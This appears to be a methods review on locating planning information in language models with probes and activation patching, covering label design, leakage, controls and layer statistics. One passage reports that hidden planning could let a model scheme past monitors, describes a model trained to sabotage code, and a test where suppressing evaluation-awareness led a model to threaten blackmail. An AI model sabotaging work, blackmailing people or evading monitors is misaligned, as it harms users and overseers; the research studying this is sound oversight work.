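# Locating planning information inside language models: probes, causal use and activation patching

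## Planning, layers and what it means to locate information

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but some of its choices depend on words it has not produced yet. For example, a line of verse has to end in a rhyme, and an article has to agree with the noun that follows it. Researchers who study planning in language models look for the information that makes these choices possible, which may be a word the model will write later, a goal, or the time scale of a decision. They want to know where in the network this information is and whether it affects what the model writes. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that examines the computations inside a neural network to explain its behaviour.

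### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass every token of a text through the same stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. The model continues with "Austin", though the prompt never mentions Texas.

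The model first splits the prompt into tokens. There are ten, counting the colon, if each word is a single token. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that at this point encodes little more than which token it is. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The ten vectors then pass through the layers, and each layer adds something to each vector.

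A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position by itself. Attention has several heads that run in parallel. At every position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. If a head at "is" puts almost all its weight on "Dallas", it carries information about Dallas to the end of the prompt. The MLP then expands the vector at each position into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result to the original size before adding it to the stream. MLPs often recall facts, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,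 a survey of the field. One such fact is that Dallas is in Texas.

Since both parts only ever add to the stream, its value after layer L is a sum:

h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, and a(k) and m(k) are what attention and the MLP add in layer k. The formula leaves out some rescaling between the parts. It makes sense to ask where information is located because these contributions are summed. Whatever layer 12 adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it, and a researcher can in principle ask which term introduced a given piece of information.

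After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Austin" scores highest. The model writes it, appends it to the prompt and runs again for the next token.

Attention heads take no information from later tokens. If the activation at "is" contains information about a word five tokens later, the model has computed that information from the ten tokens before "is". *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the general point that a deterministic model's activations contain no knowledge that the input lacks, which leaves researchers to study how the model organises the information and whether it uses it.

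In a model with forty layers, a ten-token text gives 400 sites where a researcher can read or change an activation. Each site is identified by its token's position in the text and by its layer, which counts steps of processing. Sion warns against treating a profile across layers as a record of deliberation. Neuroscientists have recorded activity in the hippocampus of rats reaching a junction in a maze that represents places ahead along one arm and then along another. A signal that changes between layers 10 and 20 of a transformer is not, on its own, evidence of a similar process.

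What researchers find depends on which layers they examine. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, used a technique that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists were mostly noise. In the last few layers, they contained the next token. In between, they often contained words from neither the prompt nor the output. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five in numerals, for example, the lists included "halfway" and "done". The middle layers are therefore the natural first place to look for information about what comes later.

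For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues broke the MLPs' activity down into features and drew a graph of which features raise which others. "Dallas" features raise "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to raise features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route. The researchers then tested the graph by changing features in the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made the model write "Sacramento".

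Mechanistic interpretability tries, roughly, to explain which components of a model compute what, and from which inputs. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the activations and transformations that together produce a particular behaviour, and "circuit" for the graph that describes it, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges. These explanations are still incomplete. Lindsey's team reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they think they captured a small fraction of what the model does.

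### Forward and backward planning

The "Texas" step in the Dallas prompt is reasoning but hardly planning, because it helps the model predict the very next token, and planning requires a later target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where the target is only slightly further ahead. The next word should be an article, and the right article depends on a noun the model has yet to write. A model that has not already selected a noun can do little better than "a", which is more common than "an".

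Suppose that the activation at "is" contains a representation of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen call this planning only if the representation meets two conditions. It must cause the model to produce "accountant" at a position later than the next token, which is forward planning, and to produce words that prepare for it, here "an", which is backward planning. They found features that met these conditions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, the largest whose features they examined.

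A representation can satisfy the forward condition but not the backward one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin as early as the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would have written "is" in between anyway, because predicting that word doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas.

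Evidence of planning needs to be causal, because a probe may be able to predict a later word from an activation even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but nobody would want to call that a plan.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines planning differently. In forward planning, a model creates representations that encode properties of a later word, and in backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the words before it. The definition requires a causal effect on the later word only for "successful" planning, so a result can count as forward planning in one paper but not in another. The causal definition seems better because it rules out the even-number case and commits the researcher to a test. *What's the Plan?* also separates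 implicit planning, which takes place in the activations, from explicit planning, which the model writes out in its output. Hanna and Ameisen call implicit planning "latent".

Neither definition is demanding. The target may be a single noun two tokens away, and the model need not search through alternatives or order a long series of steps. Maar and colleagues address the sceptical argument that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. They reply that people also have limited general planning abilities, yet still plan ahead when they speak. This reply works because the claim being defended is modest. Evidence that a model holds a rhyme word in advance is little evidence that it could schedule a building project.

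### Information that bears on a plan without being one

Much of what researchers have located is not a plan under any of these definitions. Time horizon is the clearest case. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) point out that the same instruction calls for a different plan when the outcome matters this afternoon than when it matters in ten years, and that prompts seldom state which is meant. Inferring a ten-year horizon gives a model information that any sensible plan should take into account, but does not by itself settle any of the plan's steps. Similarly, a model that represents the goal of reaching a maze's exit does not necessarily represent a route, since many routes could lead there.

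The number of steps left is harder to classify, and papers treat it inconsistently. *How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that a linear probe can estimate from a single activation how much more text the model will write. The paper avoids the word "plan" because its results don't show that the model uses the estimate. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it worked through a navigation task. The best probe predicted the next move with 66 per cent accuracy after the model had reasoned about the task, against a baseline of 25 per cent. The paper treats evidence about the length of the remaining path as a further sign that the model encodes "coarse plans". Remaining text and remaining path length are similar quantities, and the more cautious wording fits the evidence better in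 both cases, because probing alone cannot distinguish a plan from a running estimate of how things are likely to go.

The distinction also affects what an experimenter can check. If a model has planned a word, changing the representation of that word should make a different word appear at a known place, with different words leading up to it. A time horizon isn't tied to a particular token, so showing that a model uses one requires finding a behaviour that should differ between short and long horizons, such as a recommendation, and then deciding what counts as a long-horizon recommendation. Gupta and Shenk acknowledge that their work does not include such a behavioural analysis.

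### Decodable, used, explained

"The model represents the planned word at layer 30" can mean at least three things, and they need different experiments.

The weakest reading is that the information is decodable at that site. The evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place this evidence on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", association. In their example, a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request. This shows that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since some other concept in an earlier layer could be driving both the activation and the behaviour. The layer with the highest probe score also need not be the important one. *What Would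 Falsify It?* (2026), which examines claims about how models explain their own decisions, notes that when a cue enters as words in the prompt, activations encode it most literally in early layers close to those words, where the model has transformed it least. Layer 3 scored highest in that study, but the score did not indicate where the model used the cue.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information at that site. To support it, researchers have to change the activation and observe the effect on the output. They can remove a direction, add one, or replace the whole activation with one from a different prompt, which is called activation patching. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the need for such tests with a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The researchers asked Claude to pick a sport silently and then name it. Before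 Claude answered, "soccer" could be read from the activations, but that pattern might not have affected the answer. When the researchers replaced it with an equally strong pattern for rugby, Claude answered "rugby".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use separate terms for information that a probe can read and information that affects the model's output. A site has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe there predicts the coming rhyme word much better than probes at other positions do. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activation with one from a run with another rhyme pulls the output towards that rhyme. In the largest models of three families, they found a planning-compatible representation at the line break between two verses, but the line break was a causally active planning site only in Gemma-3-27B. With probing alone, they would have wrongly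 identified it as a planning site in the other models, where it has almost no effect on what the model writes.

Evidence of causal use also has limits. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues allow the conclusion that intervening at the site changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. An intervention also doesn't show how the information got there. Sion separates the content of a representation from the processing that built it. A model could work out a future state during the current run or retrieve a stored association, and the resulting activation might influence the output equally in both cases.

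The strongest claim is that researchers know the mechanism, meaning which components write the information at the site, which later components read it, and how reading it changes the output. To support this claim, researchers restrict patching to single routes between components, or build feature circuits like the one for Dallas and test the links. Joshi and colleagues place the claim that a circuit is a key mediator of some behaviour on the top rung of Pearl's ladder, which concerns counterfactuals, or what the model would have done on a particular prompt under an intervention nobody carried out. The usual evidence is that removing the circuit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested. This supports only a claim on the middle rung, which concerns interventions, and it does not show that no other circuit could account for the behaviour. The case for a mechanism is stronger when many interventions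 on the writers, the readers and the site itself give consistent results.

### Why location matters

Planning that stays in the activations is invisible to anyone who reads only the output. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model could therefore scheme without alerting external monitors. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Reading the activations is another way to check, provided one knows which layers and positions to read. Anthropic tried this on a model that its researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests with unremarkable output, the activations at the start of the response contained "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", while those of an unmodified model contained no such words. These readings can reveal a possible problem, but researchers have to intervene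 on the activations to find out whether the concept affects behaviour. In a staged scenario that tempts an email assistant to blackmail an executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never does so, and its activations contain "fake" and "fictional" before it starts writing. When the researchers switched off the patterns for these and related words, the model threatened blackmail in some of the runs.

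## Preparing prompts and training a probe at every layer

A probe can only learn to predict what its training labels describe, so a probing study starts with the choice of a variable, such as whether a deadline is days or decades away, or which word will end the next line of a poem. Researchers must be able to determine the variable's value for every prompt without looking at the activations. They can take the value from the prompt or from what the model goes on to write, and this choice changes what a high probe score means.

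### Where the labels come from

Suppose a prompt contains "by tonight" and a researcher labels it "short-term". A probe that predicts this label from an activation shows that the activation contains information about the prompt. Gupta and Shenk's time-horizon probes are of this kind, so they provide no evidence about what the model is going to write.

To find out whether a model's future output can be read from its activations, researchers let the model respond and use the response as the label. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had generated any tokens, to predict attributes of the whole response, such as its length. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* labelled activations with the next ten moves the agent made.

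The probe's labels must come from text written by the model being tested. Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had each model they were testing write its own. If they had kept Claude's rhyme words as labels, they would have been testing whether one model's activations predict another model's choices. They also used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the highest-scoring token, so each prompt has exactly one label. With random sampling, the same activation can precede different words, which limits a probe's accuracy for reasons unrelated to planning.

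Output labels have a weakness too. Requests for essays get longer answers than requests for the name of a capital city, so a probe can predict length by detecting the word "essay". The length is decodable in that case, but a reader could also predict it from the prompt alone.

### Writing pairs of prompts

The standard design is the minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the variable being probed. An invented example is "The clinic should replace its scanner this week" and "The clinic should replace its scanner in ten years". Both mention the clinic and the scanner, so a probe can't use those words to tell the prompts apart.

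When a person or a language model writes thousands of prompt pairs, the two prompts in a pair can easily differ in more than time horizon. Long-term prompts tend to include words like "strategic" and short-term prompts words like "urgent", so the probe may be detecting tone. Gupta and Shenk banned such words, asked for time phrases of similar length, and put the phrase at the start of about half the sentences and at the end of the others.

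Even a perfectly matched pair of prompts differs in the phrase that states the value, so the probe may detect only the words "ten years". Researchers can write a second set of prompts that only imply the value, with the clinic either rescheduling an appointment or training its own surgeons. But the prompts in these pairs differ in several words, and the probe could detect any of those instead. This trade-off seems unavoidable, so a sensible compromise is to write both kinds and test whether a probe trained on one works on the other.

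Before training a probe, researchers should also check that the model's behaviour responds to the variable. For rhymes, this means checking that the model's couplets rhyme. Gupta and Shenk asked each of their models to classify the prompts as short or long. Pythia-12B classified only 63 per cent of the explicit prompts correctly, where guessing gives 50, yet probes on its activations were 99 per cent accurate. Pythia may have been bad at following the format of the question, or the probe may have detected a distinction that the model could make little use of.

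### From prompts to a training set

The next choice is which token position to probe. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last prompt token is the first position where an activation can contain information from the whole prompt, and the model has not yet written anything. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used this position to read the model's state just before it answers. *LARFT* (2026), which studies how well models follow length instructions, probed at the first and last generated tokens. If a probe can predict the total length at the first token, that suggests the model planned the length. At the last token, the probe could be reading a count of the tokens already written, so a high score there is not evidence of planning.

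Researchers should choose the token position by its role in the text, because tokenisers differ. Gemma-3 splits a comma and a line break into two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them into one. The token before the one containing the line break is therefore the comma in Gemma-3 and the rhyme word in the other two.

Running a prompt through the model once gives an activation at every layer for the chosen token. For 1,000 prompts, 40 layers and 5,000 numbers per activation, this comes to 200 million numbers, or about 400 megabytes at 16-bit precision. This is rarely too much to store, but layer numbering can cause mistakes. Yen (2026) points out in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* that a widely used software library counts the starting vectors as layer 0. The version Yen used also rescaled the last layer before returning it. As a result, the average vector length fell from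 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28, and the last layer wasn't on the same scale as the others.

Researchers then divide the prompts into a training set and a test set, keeping both members of each pair in the same set. Each of Yen's pairs had one prompt whose text agreed with a known answer and one whose text contradicted it. When Yen split the prompts at random, the probe at layer 8 was right on 24 per cent of the test prompts, far worse than guessing. Many test prompts had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label, and the probe reproduced that label. When Yen kept the pairs together, accuracy was 56 per cent.

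Leakage can also inflate a score. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained probes to detect false answers to questions about scientists, and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). For one probe on a Mistral model, AUROC was 0.68 when no scientist appeared in both the training and test sets, and 0.87 when the split ignored names. But in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping variants of the same problem in the same set changed AUROC by no more than 0.003. It is hard to know in advance how much leakage will affect the score, so it is safest to group examples by pair, template, and any recurring name or scenario when splitting the data. For the same reason, researchers should calculate the mean and spread for standardising activations from the training set alone.

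### The probe and its loss

A linear probe for a variable with several classes has the form

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation, W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b has one number per class. Wh + b gives each class a score s, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of class k is exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j). For a quantity such as the number of steps left, researchers leave out the softmax and predict the number directly, as Barez and colleagues note.

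With only two classes, the formula simplifies to

P(long) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c)))

where w is the "long" row of W minus the "short" row, and c is the difference between the two entries of b. All the probe does is measure how far the activation lies along the direction w, which researchers can later remove or add.

Training looks for the W and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ log p_i(y_i) + λ‖W‖²

over N training examples, where p_i(y_i) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example i. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. The second is L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. It is there because activations have so many dimensions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* had 100 prompts and 8,192 numbers per activation, and a probe of that size fits its training data perfectly whether or not there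 is anything to find. The researchers chose λ by a second round of cross-validation inside the training data, so that the test prompts had no influence on it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used ridge regression instead, which replaces the cross-entropy with squared error. The best weights then have an exact solution, (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where the rows of X are the training activations and Y contains the labels. This is convenient for anyone who has to fit a probe at every layer.

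A linear probe can be large. Ma and Rui's probes have one output for every token in the vocabulary, so a probe for Gemma-3-27B has 262,208 rows of 5,376 weights, or 1.4 billion weights in total. It is trained on 1,000 couplets, but it can learn to predict only words that occur among its training labels.

### Linear or nonlinear

Most researchers start with linear probes. Attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so whatever a linear probe can read is in a form that later components could read too. A nonlinear probe, usually a small MLP, may compute something that the model hasn't. For example, if an activation encodes two numbers, the probe could learn to multiply them, so predicting their product correctly would not show that the model had computed it.

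The extra flexibility of an MLP probe often makes no difference. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), replacing a linear probe with an MLP changed AUROC on a truth-detection task by 0.001 on average across 13 models. The grid-navigation study appears to be an exception. Its linear probe identified 39 per cent of the cells in an 11-by-11 grid and its MLP probe identified 76 per cent, so the researchers concluded that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

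This conclusion doesn't follow. Each probe took an activation and the coordinates of one cell as input, and predicted what was in that cell. A linear probe adds the contribution of the activation to that of the coordinates. The activation can therefore make "wall" more likely across the whole grid, but not at one particular cell alone, even if it encodes every wall linearly. A fairer comparison would use a separate linear probe for each cell.

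The same researchers used a more elaborate probe, a small transformer, to read out the agent's next ten moves. They had it predict all ten at once, because a probe that could see its own earlier predictions might continue the route by itself. They also compared versions with one, two and four layers, and argued that larger versions should consistently do better if the probe were solving the maze. The larger versions did not consistently do better. This check is useful but not decisive, because the largest version may have overfitted its 3,000 training examples.

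### Controls and the errors they catch

The most common control is to shuffle the labels, train a new probe and test it on held-out prompts. A score well above chance means something is wrong with the procedure. The researcher may have scored the probe on its own training data, or picked the best of many layers after seeing the test results. With few prompts, the spread of the shuffled scores is also informative. *From Behavior to Mechanism* measured it by repeating its whole procedure 200 times per layer.

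Shuffling the labels tests little else, because no classifier, however powerful, can predict random labels for prompts it hasn't seen, so its accuracy will be close to chance. Gupta and Shenk's probes scored about 50 per cent when trained on shuffled labels, and they concluded that the probe's capacity could not explain its accuracy on the real ones. But a probe that had only learned which words go with which label would also have scored about 50 per cent after shuffling.

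A baseline that uses only the words reveals this error. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that predicted which of ten emotions a description expressed, with 63.6 per cent accuracy at the best layer. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 10.6 per cent, which suggests 53 points of signal. But a classifier using only word counts scored 54.6 per cent, and a probe on the token vectors, before the first layer, scored 54.5 per cent, so the model's layers had added about nine points.

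Such a baseline takes little compute. The usual version, TF-IDF, counts the words in each prompt and gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also tried pairs of words, short sequences of characters and prompt length alone, and used the character sequences as its baseline because they performed best. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

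A word counter would classify the two clinic prompts correctly every time, so no probe could beat it. The model may still represent time, but we can't use these prompts to distinguish a representation of time from a trace of the phrase. Gupta and Shenk's three probe controls do not include a words-only baseline. Such a baseline would be most useful for their implicit prompts, where a word counter might, for instance, learn to associate "portfolio" with the long term.

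Control tasks address a related worry, that the probe has memorised words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Unlike shuffled labels, a probe can learn these, but only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

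| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have similar accuracy, but the MLP can memorise more. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6 per cent) than one on the first, but had higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have been more accurate only because it makes words easier to tell apart. Some papers, including Gupta and Shenk's, now use "selectivity" to mean real accuracy minus shuffled-label accuracy, which is a much weaker test.

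Researchers disagreed early on about whether control tasks were the right remedy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that they are unlike language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in a control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how few bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which reflects the effort of extracting the information as well as the final accuracy. In research on planning, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed activations into a small set of codes instead of using supervised probes, and measured how much the codes for the prompt reveal about those for later text. But the compressor is a trained network that discards information, and they rely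 only on comparisons within one setting.

The idea behind control tasks is still useful if researchers adapt it to whatever the probe might be exploiting. In planning studies this is often position, because a probe can estimate how much text remains from how much has already been written. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so these probes could also have relied on position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average in the two models, so they were detecting more than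 position.

Random directions test whether a contrast is so easy that almost any direction would separate it. Yen changed a year in each biography, then asked a model to split the biographies into separate claims. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the false one in 62. A probe trained on different data separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.91 at layer 19, but the band containing 95 per cent of the random directions' scores reached 0.92. After Yen corrected for the number of layers tested, only the last layer stood out, and that result depended on how Yen drew the random directions. The spread of the random scores is important to report because directions that score 10 and 90 per cent have the same average as directions that all score 50. Gupta and Shenk give averages close to 50 per cent for their random directions, which could fit either case.

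Training probes on unrelated text shows whether the signal is specific to the task. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the token eight places ahead in general text. These did no better than a baseline of token frequencies, so activations don't routinely reveal words that far ahead. Their couplet probes did much better, but a rhyme is easier to guess than an arbitrary token, because a first line ending in "fright" narrows the options to "night", "light" and a few others. A classifier given only the words of the couplets would be a closer comparison.

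Finally, testing on new templates shows whether the probe has learned the phrasing of the training prompts. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trained probes to detect four types of error in written reasoning and tested them on a fifth. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on prompts whose wording points to the wrong answer. The probes were 79 per cent accurate on these prompts, against about 62 per cent for the stronger text classifiers. This result is more convincing than a higher score on prompts that resemble the training set.

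### A best layer that isn't one

Suppose a researcher tests probes from 40 layers on the same 200 prompts. The probe at layer 18 gets 198 right (99 per cent), which no other probe beats, and the probe at layer 27 gets 195 (97.5 per cent). These scores alone don't show that the information is "best represented at layer 18".

The usual 95 per cent interval for a proportion, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), would run from 97.6 to 100.4 per cent for layer 18, which is impossible. The Wilson interval behaves better close to 100 per cent:

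[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 200 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is 96.4 to 99.7 per cent for layer 18 and 94.3 to 98.9 per cent for layer 27. The intervals overlap substantially.

Because both probes saw the same prompts, a paired test can detect a difference even when their separate intervals overlap. It uses only the prompts on which the two layers disagree. Layer 18 made two errors and layer 27 made five. If layer 27's errors include both of layer 18's, the layers disagree on three prompts, and layer 18 is right on all three. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so p = 0.25. If the layers share no errors, layer 18 is right on five of the seven disagreements, and p = 0.45. The difference isn't significant whichever prompts they got wrong. The test requires a saved result for each prompt. Ma and Rui did not save these, so they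 had to use an approximate interval when they compared probes at two positions.

The researcher also chose layer 18 because it had the highest accuracy of the 40 layers. If the true accuracy were 97.5 per cent at every layer, each would still have a 12 per cent chance of getting at least 198 right, and on average about five of the 40 would do so. *PRISM* (2026) warns that its own intervals for individual layers do not account for having picked the highest. One remedy is to choose the layer on one part of the data and report its accuracy on another. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) did this and found that reporting the peak would have added between 0.001 and 0.019 to its accuracies. That is small in most studies, but here the whole difference is 0.015.

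With 2,000 prompts and the same percentages, the intervals would be 98.5 to 99.4 and 96.7 to 98.1, and the researcher could conclude that the two layers differ. The difference would still be just one and a half points, and both layers have the information.

### Reading a curve across layers

Gupta and Shenk's probes peaked at around 99 per cent in every model, and they describe the distinction between short and long horizons as decodable "essentially everywhere". A curve like this can't locate the information, because layers only add to the residual stream, and information that reaches a position tends to stay readable there. And when all the scores are close to the maximum, which layer scores highest depends on a handful of prompts.

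Even when probe scores are well below the maximum, the curve across layers often has no clear peak. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a broad plateau in the upper-middle layers. In the smaller of two models, AUROC was highest at layer 23, at 0.726, but the interval there overlapped with those of most neighbouring layers. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) calculates an interval for the best layer by resampling the data thousands of times and recording which layer scores highest each time. If the best layer ranges from 12 to 30, a paper should report that range.

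The layer with the most accurate probe on the training task may not be the most useful one. Yen selected layer 20 because its probe had the highest accuracy on held-out examples of that task, at 88 per cent, but the probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the biography claims. The probe from layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.98 on the claims, despite a lower accuracy of 82 per cent on the training task.

A more informative summary gives the margin over the strongest words-only baseline at every layer, the first layer where that margin is clearly above zero, and the range of layers indistinguishable from the best. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. If every layer scores near the ceiling, the task needs to be harder. Researchers can replace two classes with a graded scale, train on fewer examples or test on new templates. They can also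 use conditional probing, which measures only what a layer adds to a baseline such as the first layer. To compare models of different depths, *Represented but misread* (2026) fixed the layer in advance at two thirds of the way through each network, which avoids giving deeper models more chances to produce a high peak.

When probe scores plateau across layers, researchers also have no reason to restrict later interventions to the highest-scoring layer. Ma and Rui patched every layer in turn, regardless of its probe score.

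## What the location of a concept contributes to a mechanistic explanation

A layer profile is the curve of probe scores from the first layer to the last. It has several uses in explaining how a model plans, even if researchers can patch every layer and might reasonably skip the probes. Each use depends on an assumption that researchers cannot check from the profile alone.

### What a layer profile is for

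A profile can shorten the list of sites to intervene on. One run of a model gives the activations at all its sites, so probing 1,000 ten-token prompts in a 40-layer model takes 1,000 runs, while patching each of the 400 sites separately takes 400,000. The shorter list saves work only if the model uses the information at the sites where the probe reads it well. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probes could read a rough map of the grid from a single layer, at the formatting tokens that end the prompt. In preliminary experiments, the researchers then replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Patching one layer at the formatting tokens had no effect on the agent's choice of moves. Patching affected the choice only when they patched all the layers at once, at either the tokens that spell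 out the grid or the last token before the move, so a shortlist of single layers would not have helped.

Profiles can also suggest the order of computation. If one property becomes readable at layer 8 and another at layer 20, the model may have computed them in that order, and perhaps the second from the first. This inference holds only if both probes are equally sensitive and the second property is absent before layer 20, rather than encoded in a form that the probe can't read.

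In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used probes on prompt activations to predict six attributes of the coming response, in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted the response's length and number of reasoning steps best from the middle layers. They predicted the animal that would appear in a story and the answer to a multiple-choice question best from later layers. They predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth, about equally well from all but the first few layers. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy that runs from basic behavioural patterns to complex structural decisions.

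But the six probes used different data and predicted different kinds of target. A model is more likely to get a hard question wrong, and a probe on early layers may detect difficulty from the question's wording. The order would then reflect how much information the prompt contains about each attribute. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal probe on Llama-3-8B, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first, which suggests no order.

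A linear probe's weight vector w is also a candidate direction for later interventions. Researchers who intervene along w assume that later layers respond to w itself, not just to something correlated with it in the training prompts. Dong's team used small MLPs as probes, which don't supply a single direction. *How Much is Left?* used a linear probe for response length, and adding the probe's direction at one layer made answers longer or shorter, although the best layer for reading a property may not be the best for steering it.

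Probe results can be compared across models only if the probes face equally hard tasks. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained linear probes on two open models as they edited real software over dozens of steps. The probes predicted, among other things, whether the current code would pass its tests. They worked best in the middle layers of both models, but AUROC was about 0.10 higher in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B than in Laguna-XS.2. Silva and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how readable this information is but not in where it is. But each model produced its own runs, and Qwen typically made half as many edits per run as Laguna, so some of the gap may come from the runs rather than the representations. The location is also approximate, because the researchers probed only layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40.

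Monitoring is the least demanding use because the model doesn't have to use the information, but the probe has to keep working on data unlike its training set. The coding probes lost only 0.04 to 0.09 AUROC on most properties when Silva's team moved them from one benchmark to another. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a probe to decide whether Qwen3-32B needed to write out its reasoning. If the probe was confident of the final answer after five tokens, the researchers stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly. They could skip the reasoning for 16 per cent of common-sense questions, and average accuracy across twelve tasks fell by just 0.03 points. On average, though, they could skip it for only 2.8 per cent of problems, because most of the tasks did need the reasoning.

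### How far ahead probes can read

In 2024, Men and colleagues studied look-ahead in Blocksworld, a task in which a planner restacks blocks into a goal arrangement. According to Dong and colleagues, that work suggested that models consider several planning steps at once. Later studies have measured how far ahead a probe can read, and the distance depends heavily on how precise the target is.

Response length is a coarse target, and probes can estimate it before the model writes anything. *How Much is Left?* trained linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On everyday tasks such as maths problems and trivia, the probe's average error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times the error from always guessing the median length. The probe read all the layers together, so the results don't show how well length can be estimated from each layer.

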